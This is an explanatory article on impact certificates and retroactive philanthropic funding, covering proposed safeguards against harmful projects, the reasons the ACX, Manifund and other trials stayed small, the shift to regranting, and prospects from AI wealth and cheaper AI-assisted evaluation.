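The impactmarkets.io team had already proposed a remedy called Attributed Impact. Retroactive funders would estimate what a project's expected value had been before it began and what its value appeared to be now, then pay no more than the lower figure. In the example above, the expected value was minus $100,000, so the funder would pay nothing even if the project succeeded, and investors who knew this would have no reason to buy.

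The 2024 ACX market's pricing rule has the same effect if funders apply it literally, because they would have granted nothing to a project they expected to do harm.

But funders would have to go back to forecasting, which retroactive funding was meant to spare them. Alexander accepted that this made certificates less useful, though he thought it was somewhat easier to see whether a plan might do harm than whether it would work. Funders would also make fewer forecasts, because they could ignore the projects that had failed.

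However, funders would make these forecasts after learning that the project had gone well, which tends to make the original danger look smaller. Suppose the funder in the example decides after a success that the chance of harm had been only 20 per cent. The project then seems to have been worth $20,000 in expectation, so the funder pays that amount. Investors who foresee this mistake will pay up to $10,000 for the certificates at the start. Forecasts recorded before the work began would reduce this bias, but someone would have to make them for every project.

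The remedy also depends on every buyer using it. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer expected some funders to follow a simpler rule, such as buying whatever good they like. Careful funders can't undo the effect of a careless one by staying out of the market.

A founder could also start with a safe project and add a dangerous part later. Drescher and colleagues answered that the certificate wouldn't cover the new work, because the certificate described a different project. Ofer replied that the description might be too vague to exclude the new work, particularly if the project was to found an organisation. The 2023 mini-grants support Ofer, because Alexander still offered to buy Devansh Mehta's certificates after Mehta had switched to a different project. That change was harmless, but it shows that a sympathetic buyer can overlook a mismatch between the plan and the work.

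### Screening, deposits and safer subjects

Organisers can refuse to list a dangerous project, which stops it from raising money on their site whatever later buyers might do. But this means judging every proposal, and a cautious organiser may reject the unusual ideas that the market was supposed to help. One participant in the discussion suggested linking each certificate to a public forum thread where people could raise concerns. Ofer doubted this would work, because people avoid criticising one another's projects in public and a warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to it. On a blockchain where anyone can create a certificate, there may be no organiser who can remove a dangerous one.

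Organisers also have a conflict of interest. They could sell certificates for having created their market if it does a great deal of good, but they owe nothing if it does harm. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer therefore wanted funders to support work on impact markets only through ordinary grants.

A forum user called Harsimony proposed requiring participants to put down a deposit, which the retroactive funder could destroy if the project did more harm than good. In the example, investors expect a profit of $20,000 and would lose the deposit half the time, so any deposit above $40,000 would deter them. Rare disasters require much larger deposits. With the same expected profit and a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm, the deposit would have to exceed $2 million. Few founders could raise that much, and requiring it would discourage risky projects that were worth trying. Someone would also have to estimate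 the danger in advance to set the amount.

Other participants preferred compulsory insurance. An insurer would promise to pay for all the harm a project did, as judged afterwards by a trusted panel, and would forecast that harm when setting its price. In the example, the insurer would expect to pay out $150,000 on average and would have to charge at least that much, which is three times what the certificates could sell for, so the project wouldn't go ahead.

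Insurance is the most complete remedy in theory because someone pays for the harm. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that threatened civilisation. The panel would also have to recognise harm, and GiveWiki's evaluators often had to guess whether finished AI research had been useful at all. None of the trials is known to have required a deposit or insurance.

Keeping risky subjects out is much simpler. When a reader of *A team associated with Manifold Markets has created a prototype market for minting and trading impact certificates* asked about harmful projects in 2023, an organiser replied that they had chosen forecasting partly because it seemed less risky than AI or biotechnology. According to *What happened to impact markets*, they also chose it because Alexander, and perhaps Manifold, could act as the buyer in that subject.

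A market limited to safe subjects can't fund AI safety research, which is what some of the richest potential buyers want. The line between safe and unsafe subjects isn't always clear either. A good forecast of which machine learning technique will prove most powerful could help someone build it.

### What the organisers did

The impactmarkets.io team said it had spent June 2021 to March 2022 almost entirely on the possible dangers. It thought giving up impact markets because of these dangers would be like giving up self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. The site ran on an ordinary server, so the team could delete a certificate or shut everything down. The team promised to set up a working group on risks, cancelled any contest for July 2022, and offered Cotton-Barratt and Ofer places on a committee to review certificates.

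Cotton-Barratt and Ofer asked that nobody launch a market without at least a weak consensus among effective altruists. The team pointed out that it had already launched one, and continued its contest for EA Forum posts. A team member thought a post on the future of nuclear war might be the riskiest entry, because it could give ideas to someone malicious, but that it could also be the most valuable. The contest can't have encouraged much dangerous writing, since most of the entries were written before it began.

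In the 2023 mini-grants, the organisers were prepared to ban a dangerous project or refuse to buy its certificates, but there is no sign that they had to. *Impact market mini grants results* describes the failures as projects that collapsed and lost their investors' money, and mentions no damage to anyone else.

Alexander set out stronger precautions for the 2024 market in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*. He considered AI safety and effective-altruist community building "especially dangerous here". He and Manifund would check projects before listing them and remove any that risked severe harm. They would also encourage the final buyers to refuse projects that, given what people knew beforehand, could have caused harm. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than paying for expected value, because a very promising project with a small chance of harm could get nothing.

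In the same announcement, however, Alexander said he was reluctant to fund AI safety and community building himself because he found them difficult to judge and had possible conflicts of interest. These projects were therefore more likely than others to end up on the market. Munn later advertised AI alignment among the subjects on offer, and investors funded several projects connected with AI safety. The organisers had evidently decided to check individual projects rather than exclude the whole field.

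It is unclear whether Alexander or Manifund removed any projects for potential harm. Neither appears to have named an excluded project, and Manifund mentions no check for harm in its description of who could take part. Alexander also didn't report how many applicants failed to qualify for the market, or why.

None of the funded projects is known to have done serious harm, but harm can be hard to judge. For example, Cameron Jones's method of making a language model pass as human in the Turing test is useful to people who study deception by AI, but it might also help people who want to deceive. The final buyers made no known purchases, so there is no evidence of how they would have applied Alexander's request.

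Investors funded 30 projects in the 2023 and 2024 rounds combined. Even if one in a hundred such projects did serious harm, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of the 30 did. The absence of known disasters therefore rules out only a very high rate of harm, and only harm that someone would have noticed by now.

The 2024 market also gave investors little reason to back a dangerous project on the small chance that it would be a great success. No buyer was guaranteed, and investors could not make a cash profit.

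## Why most trials stayed small

The largest certificate round by amount invested was the 2024 ACX market, which raised about $50,000 from investors. Manifund, the website that hosted it, distributed far more through ordinary grants. In 2023, it sent $2.012 million to 54 projects as grants and $45,000 to 34 projects through certificates. The average was about $37,000 per grant and $1,300 per certificate project.

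Organisers and critics have blamed the trials' small size on a lack of buyers, the work of judging projects, confusing rules and other problems. The trials differed enough to test some of these explanations.

### Doubt about payment

Investors may have stayed away because they doubted that anyone would pay. They did invest in the 2023 forecasting mini-grants, where Alexander guaranteed a budget of $20,000 and investors spent $33,220. In 2024 much richer funders promised only to consider buying. Apart from Anton Makiievskyi and the people whose budgets he paid for, investors put in roughly $15,000 that year, even though the market no longer required them to be wealthy.

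A reader of *What happened to impact markets* argued that retroactive funding gives people little incentive unless they are certain that funders will pay for good work. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the funder is certain to pay for success, investors break even at a price of $12,500. If there is only an even chance that the funder will pay, they need $25,000, so the funder has to offer twice as much to get the same project started.

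But guaranteed money didn't always attract investors. Open Philanthropy's essay contest had $225,000 in prizes, ChinaTalk's had $6,000, and the Manifold Community Fund had up to $30,000. The essay contests attracted almost no investment, and the Community Fund attracted little. Manifund concluded from the Open Philanthropy contest that large prizes and a well-known name were not enough to bring in investors. It also wondered whether certificates suited essays, since investors arrived after the author had finished writing.

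Much of the work in these three rounds needed little or no money in advance, so founders had less to gain from selling shares. A guaranteed buyer probably matters most for projects that can't start without outside money. No trial combined such projects with a large guaranteed budget. Optimism had the budget, but it paid projects directly, without investors.

### Three groups at once

Impact markets also have what Manifund called a cold start problem. Founders, investors and retroactive funders each have little reason to join until the others do. If this was the main obstacle, recruiting the missing group should have brought in the others.

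In 2024 Manifund had more than 50 projects on its site and five named buyers, but investors were slow to join. When it offered people $500 each to invest, 26 applied within days. Many people were evidently willing to spend time choosing projects, but few wanted to risk their own money on projects that might never find a buyer.

The type of participant in short supply also varied from trial to trial. The Impact Purchase had too few sellers, and most of the authors Manifund approached during the Open Philanthropy contest declined to create a certificate. Manifund found retroactive funders the hardest to recruit, because most donors see donations as a way to make something happen and have to be convinced that finished work is worth paying for. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* particularly invited funders from outside effective altruism, in fields such as biology and social science,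 but the five that agreed to take part were ACX Grants and four funds in or close to effective altruism.

Good investors are also scarce, because they do the work of grant evaluators, which takes skill and time. When Manifund gave five well-qualified people budgets of up to about $400,000 each to make grants, most were too busy to look for projects actively. Manifund concluded that even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. The average project that found investors in 2024 raised only about $4,200, which gave people skilled at choosing charities even less reason to study it.

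### What it costs to judge 18 small projects

Five judges valued the 18 projects in the 2023 mini-grants, and the organisers paid out about $31,000. Nobody recorded how long the judging took. For illustration, the table below assumes a judge's time is worth $100 an hour.

| Assumed time per judge on each project | Total for five judges | Cost | Share of the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 45 hours | $4,500 | 14% |
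| 1 hour | 90 hours | $9,000 | 29% |
| 2 hours | 180 hours | $18,000 | 58% |

If each judge had spent an hour on every project, their time would have cost $500 per project. The organisers bought 14 of the 18 projects for an average of $230, so judging those 14 would have cost more than twice what the organisers paid for them.

The same 90 hours of judging would cost a smaller share of the payout in a larger market. If the 18 projects had earned $3.1 million, the share would have been 0.3 per cent. Judges would presumably take more care with that much money, but even ten times as many hours would cost only 3 per cent.

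The table leaves out the work of building a website, drafting contracts and explaining the rules, much of which is the same for a small market as for a large one. Manifund wrote in its application to Y Combinator that it also spent a lot of time winning over and coordinating founders, investors and donors.

Evaluators often cut corners or dropped out, as we would expect if judging was too much work for the money involved. After its first round, The Impact Purchase had no time to write up its evaluations of the work it hadn't bought. Over time, fewer of Manifold's staff took part in the monthly evaluations for the Community Fund, and GiveWiki's volunteers gave most outputs no more than two scores. Austin Chen found judging easier, but still not easy, when all the projects were about forecasting, and he sympathised with anyone comparing applications from widely different fields.

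The work of judging projects doesn't explain why investors stayed away in 2024, since the final buyers would have done that work later. The market had also reduced the buyers' work. Alexander had to consider 351 proposals for his direct grants, whereas the buyers would have had only 12 funded projects to judge. No buyer is known to have bought any of the 12, so either 12 was still too many to judge or the buyers had other reasons for not buying.

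### Confusing rules, locked profits and long waits

Confusion was common in several rounds. If it kept people out, simpler rules should bring more in. Dropping the auction for the Manifold Community Fund seemed to confuse people more, so that trial didn't show whether rules that were easier to understand would increase participation.

Investors funded 18 projects through the mini-grants, even though the process involved an auction, a new website and a test of investors' wealth. This suggests that people will learn complicated rules when they see a good enough reason. After the 2024 round, Manifund considered imitating the SAFE, a short contract in which an investor pays a startup now for shares that will be priced when a later investment is made. People would then not have had to agree on a project's value before anyone knew much about it.

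Investors put $33,220 into the mini-grants, which paid cash, and about $50,000 into the 2024 market, which paid charitable dollars. This suggests that being able to withdraw profits was not a major concern for investors, but it is weak evidence because one donor supplied most of the 2024 money and the two markets differed in many other ways.

Cash profits may not have been very attractive either. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader who paid about 50 per cent tax on extra income pointed out that donating $1,000 to charity cost him about $500 after tax relief, while $500 spent on certificates bought only $500 worth. For him, certificates had to double in value to match an ordinary donation. Some of the people investing Manifund's $500 budgets strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit at all, so the right to withdraw profits would have done little to attract them.

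The Manifold Community Fund attracted few investors even though it made offers every month, which also suggests that slow payment was not the problem. Holders accepted none of the offers until the last round. Delay by itself does not reduce an investment's value very much either. An investor who could earn 7 per cent a year elsewhere would want about 23 per cent more for waiting three years, which is a small adjustment compared with the risk that no one will buy.

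Long waits made it harder to learn from the trials. Manifund found that founders, investors and funders all posted few updates, and organisers had to wait months to find out whether a rule change had worked. Shorter rounds let organisers learn sooner but give judges fewer results to assess. One reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a market would do much better than giving out the money on the first day unless it ran for at least five years, which is longer than any of the trials allowed.

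### Grants and prizes that do much the same job

Certificates also competed with simpler ways of funding the same projects. Founders with an obviously good project could usually get a grant, and the 2024 market was open only to people ACX Grants had turned down. Donors seemed to prefer simplicity too. In 2023, about 40 people gave $95,000 to projects through Manifund's open call, which offered no return, while investors unconnected with Manifund put $40,000 into certificates.

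In 2020, Linda Linsefors gave long waits for grants as a reason to fund finished work instead. Some grants have since become quicker to obtain, and a founder who can get $100,000 from one of them has little reason to run an auction for $4,000. In autumn 2026, for example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The first application was supposed to take less than an hour, and the foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

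Another new scheme, Lightcone Commons, is a funding platform from the nonprofit behind LessWrong that addresses a problem certificates were also meant to solve. According to the platform, investors in companies want to be first because early money buys the most shares, but donors want to be last because they can save their money if someone else pays. The platform therefore splits a project's cost among the funders who want to support it, in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. If one funder is giving away $2 million and another $1 million, and both want to support a $90,000 project, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders allocate to them.

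On the platform, nobody has to put a value on a project's results, and funders can see the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit money. But only funders in the same round share the cost. Someone who supported the project two years earlier gets nothing back, so the platform gives people less reason to risk funding a project early than a working impact market would.

Another disadvantage of retroactive funding, which the reader of Chen's essay also raised, is that much of the money rewards work that would have happened anyway. In the 2022 contest for EA Forum posts, the organisers thought that only 3 of the 20 valid entries had been written because of the contest. If those three received an average share of the $10,000, only $1,500 went to work that the contest had prompted.

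Supporters reply that the payment is meant to encourage the next project. That works only if people expect another round, and the contest's organisers gave up certificates within a year. Investors could solve the problem by supplying money before the work begins, as they did for Cameron Jones's Turing test. But one of the mini-grants' organisers thought most of those projects would have gone ahead anyway. Ordinary grants can also pay for such work, but a grantmaker can at least ask what the applicant will do without the money, which is harder to answer once the work is finished.

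The reader suggested limiting a market to a small group, such as graduates of one fellowship, or giving extra money to grantees who had done well, or paying generously for work done before people applied. Chen thought all three were reasonable. He said that a narrow market would start to resemble a prize. Coefficient Giving, he said, was already giving successful groups huge sums to use more or less as they liked, though without repaying their early funders. Manifund would gladly help pay for past work, he said, but had little money of its own. The reader's last two suggestions would keep much of the reward for good work without needing certificates or investors.

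### How regranting took over at Manifund

Manifund turned to regranting partly because the mini-grants were slow. After investors bought certificates in March 2023, Chen and Rachel Weinberg had nothing else to do for six months while the founders worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether they would run a regranting programme like the Future Fund's, and introduced them to an anonymous donor with about $1.5 million to give.

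That donor chose five regrantors. Manifund then added 11 of its own, with smaller budgets totalling about $400,000. It paid for these mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. In a funding application later that year, Manifund said it had focused on regranting since May. It listed expanding that programme first and a larger test of certificates second.

The programme kept growing. Manifund allocated about $1.6 million to six AI safety experts in 2024, and 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund sought at least another $2 million and hoped for $5 million. The 2024 allocation was about 30 times what investors put into that year's certificate market.

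Regranting is much easier to organise than an impact market because it needs only one donor and some people with good judgment. Nobody has to set a price or find a buyer later.

Regranting also uses local knowledge, which was one of the best arguments for impact markets. In October 2023, for example, the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 so that Rob Long could spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded a research group, Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Becker knew enough about Long's situation to see that a small sum would help, and he didn't need to own a share of the results.

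But a donor or Manifund chooses the regrantors, whereas anyone can in principle invest in a market. Regrantors also don't lose their own money when they choose badly. Some left decisions until the last weeks of 2023, and Manifund suspected they could have made better grants earlier. It had also hoped good regrants would persuade other people to add to regrantors' budgets, but few did. Manifund picked its examples of success, such as Timaeus, in hindsight, so they don't show that regrantors choose better than investors or foundations.

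### Manifund's changing verdict on certificates

Manifund was still enthusiastic about certificates at the end of 2023, calling them its most exciting project and rating them 7 out of 10, the same as regranting. It thought they were working as intended but had not reached "product/market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them. Manifund blamed the small scale and proposed rounds ten times larger. One idea was an annual AI safety prize, modelled on the Nobel Prize, with investors betting on the entries beforehand.

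A few months later, Manifund was "less excited". Few investors had taken part, and it still hadn't found a use in which certificates led to better funding decisions. The second problem was more serious, because a small market that funded unusually good projects would be worth enlarging.

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Habryka, but nobody signed up. In the essay that followed, he still called impact markets "the best system we know of to coordinate philanthropy at scale", but gave up on Manifund's original plan to prove the idea through small tests. "At small scales, the whole endeavor isn't really worth the complication", he wrote, because good investors are scarce and coordinating everyone is expensive.

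These positions are compatible, since the costs of running a market matter less when more money is involved. But the trials don't directly support the second one. Chen relied on a comparison with the technology industry, where markets coordinate trillions of dollars. Technology investors can expect a return because customers pay for the products. Charities' beneficiaries usually can't pay, so a philanthropist has to pay instead, and the trials' organizers had great difficulty finding one who would.

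Chen had been less sure in 2023, when he wrote on Astral Codex Ten after the mini-grants that an organisation like Y Combinator, which selects early projects carefully, might do better than a competitive market. He also thought that the rule admitting only wealthy investors might have kept out people with good judgment. The 2024 market no longer had that rule, but Manifund still found no improvement in funding decisions.

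Manifund now plans to demonstrate the idea with imaginary dollars. It wants to publish estimates of how much good different organisations do, as GiveWell did in its early years, starting with a comparison of the funds that donors can give to. Donors might come to trust Manifund's valuations if the estimates are useful, but that can't show whether they would pay investors based on those valuations.

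### Selling shares in companies

Chen also suggested that founders could get many of the benefits of an impact market by starting an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A small philanthropic fund would buy shares early, and a large one such as Coefficient Giving could later pay the company for its results.

Manifund already handles investments like these. In its invitation to donors who want to make their own regrants, Manifund says that Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arranged investments in two companies, $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. If the companies repay the money or someone buys them, the proceeds normally return to the regrantor's Manifund account and can support other projects.

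Company law solves several problems that certificates created. A company keeps a record of who owns it, so two people can't each buy the whole of it, as they might if certificates for a project overlapped. Courts and investors also understand shares. Securities rules still apply, but lawyers know how to follow them. An early shareholder may be able to sell to a later investor or to whoever buys the company, although private companies often restrict this.

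Shares also stay valid when the founder changes plans. When Devansh Mehta gave up his evaluation of three charities and built a marketplace for journalism, it was unclear what his investor's certificates covered. A shareholder in Mehta's company would have owned part of whatever he built. But a philanthropist who wants to reward one piece of research has less use for a share in everything else a company does.

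Forming a company does not create a buyer for work that earns no money. Suppose a fund pays $200,000 for a fifth of a company that studies how AI systems deceive people. The company publishes research worth $2 million to the public but gives it away, so it has no revenue and its shares are worthless unless someone chooses to pay for the research. If a philanthropist awards the company $2 million and the company distributes it all to its owners, the fund gets $400,000 before tax. If no philanthropist pays, the fund is in the same position as the investors in the 2024 ACX market.

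Companies can avoid this problem by selling something. A business that tests AI systems can charge the companies that build them, but it then depends on the companies whose products it is supposed to criticise. Someone who hands out free books or runs a study group has nothing comparable to sell. People who fund a company also usually give up the tax deductions they would get for donating to a charity.

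Philanthropists can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance to buy specific work. On Manifund, a donor agreed to pay $10,000 for three long essays from The New Critic, a magazine, so the magazine knew what to produce and how much it would receive. Such agreements are harder to write for open-ended research, where nobody can say beforehand what a good result would look like.

Chen accepted that companies would not replace the nonprofits that do much of the best AI safety work. He still wanted a way to give those nonprofits' early donors something like shares, which is why Manifund has kept experimenting with impact markets.

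### New AI wealth and cheaper evaluation

The shortage of buyers might ease as people at AI companies become rich. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. A tiny fraction of that money would pay for a market large enough to make careful judging worthwhile.

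But the same wealth will also pay for grants. Manifund expects a great deal of money to reach AI safety and already sees a shortage of good projects to fund. If funders are competing for projects, fewer good founders will need investors. New donors would help impact markets mainly if they promised to spend some of their money on certificates, but earlier donors have preferred regranting and ordinary grants.

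Promises of later payment would also depend on AI companies staying valuable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. After such a crash, a founder who had already received a grant would still have the money, but an investor holding certificates might have no buyer. This is roughly what happened to the impactmarkets.io team when the Future Fund collapsed. Funders could prevent this by setting the money aside in cash, but would have to leave it unspent for years.

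Language models could make judging much cheaper. In the mini-grants illustration, if a model did most of the work and each judge spent six minutes checking its report on each project, the judging would take nine hours and cost $900, about 3 per cent of the payout. Chen thought models might also help investors by making it cheaper to price unusual assets like certificates.

Manifund tried something similar when it asked Claude to rank its past regrants, and it liked the results enough to choose its list of successes from them. This shows that such a ranking is now easy to produce, but not that it is right. Manifund judged the ranking by its own impressions, and both Manifund and Claude could see which groups had later raised more money. A model that reads a research paper still has to estimate whether the research made AI safer, which GiveWiki's evaluators found very hard.

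Better AI models could also weaken the case for impact markets. Funders are supposed to pay investors a premium because investors forecast better than funders do. One person who replied to Chen's questions said that AI systems were already superhuman at forecasting. If so, a foundation could ask a model which projects are likely to succeed and give those projects grants, without paying investors for the same forecast. Investors would then be useful mainly for information a model can't get, such as whether a particular founder keeps promises, and regrantors often have that information too.
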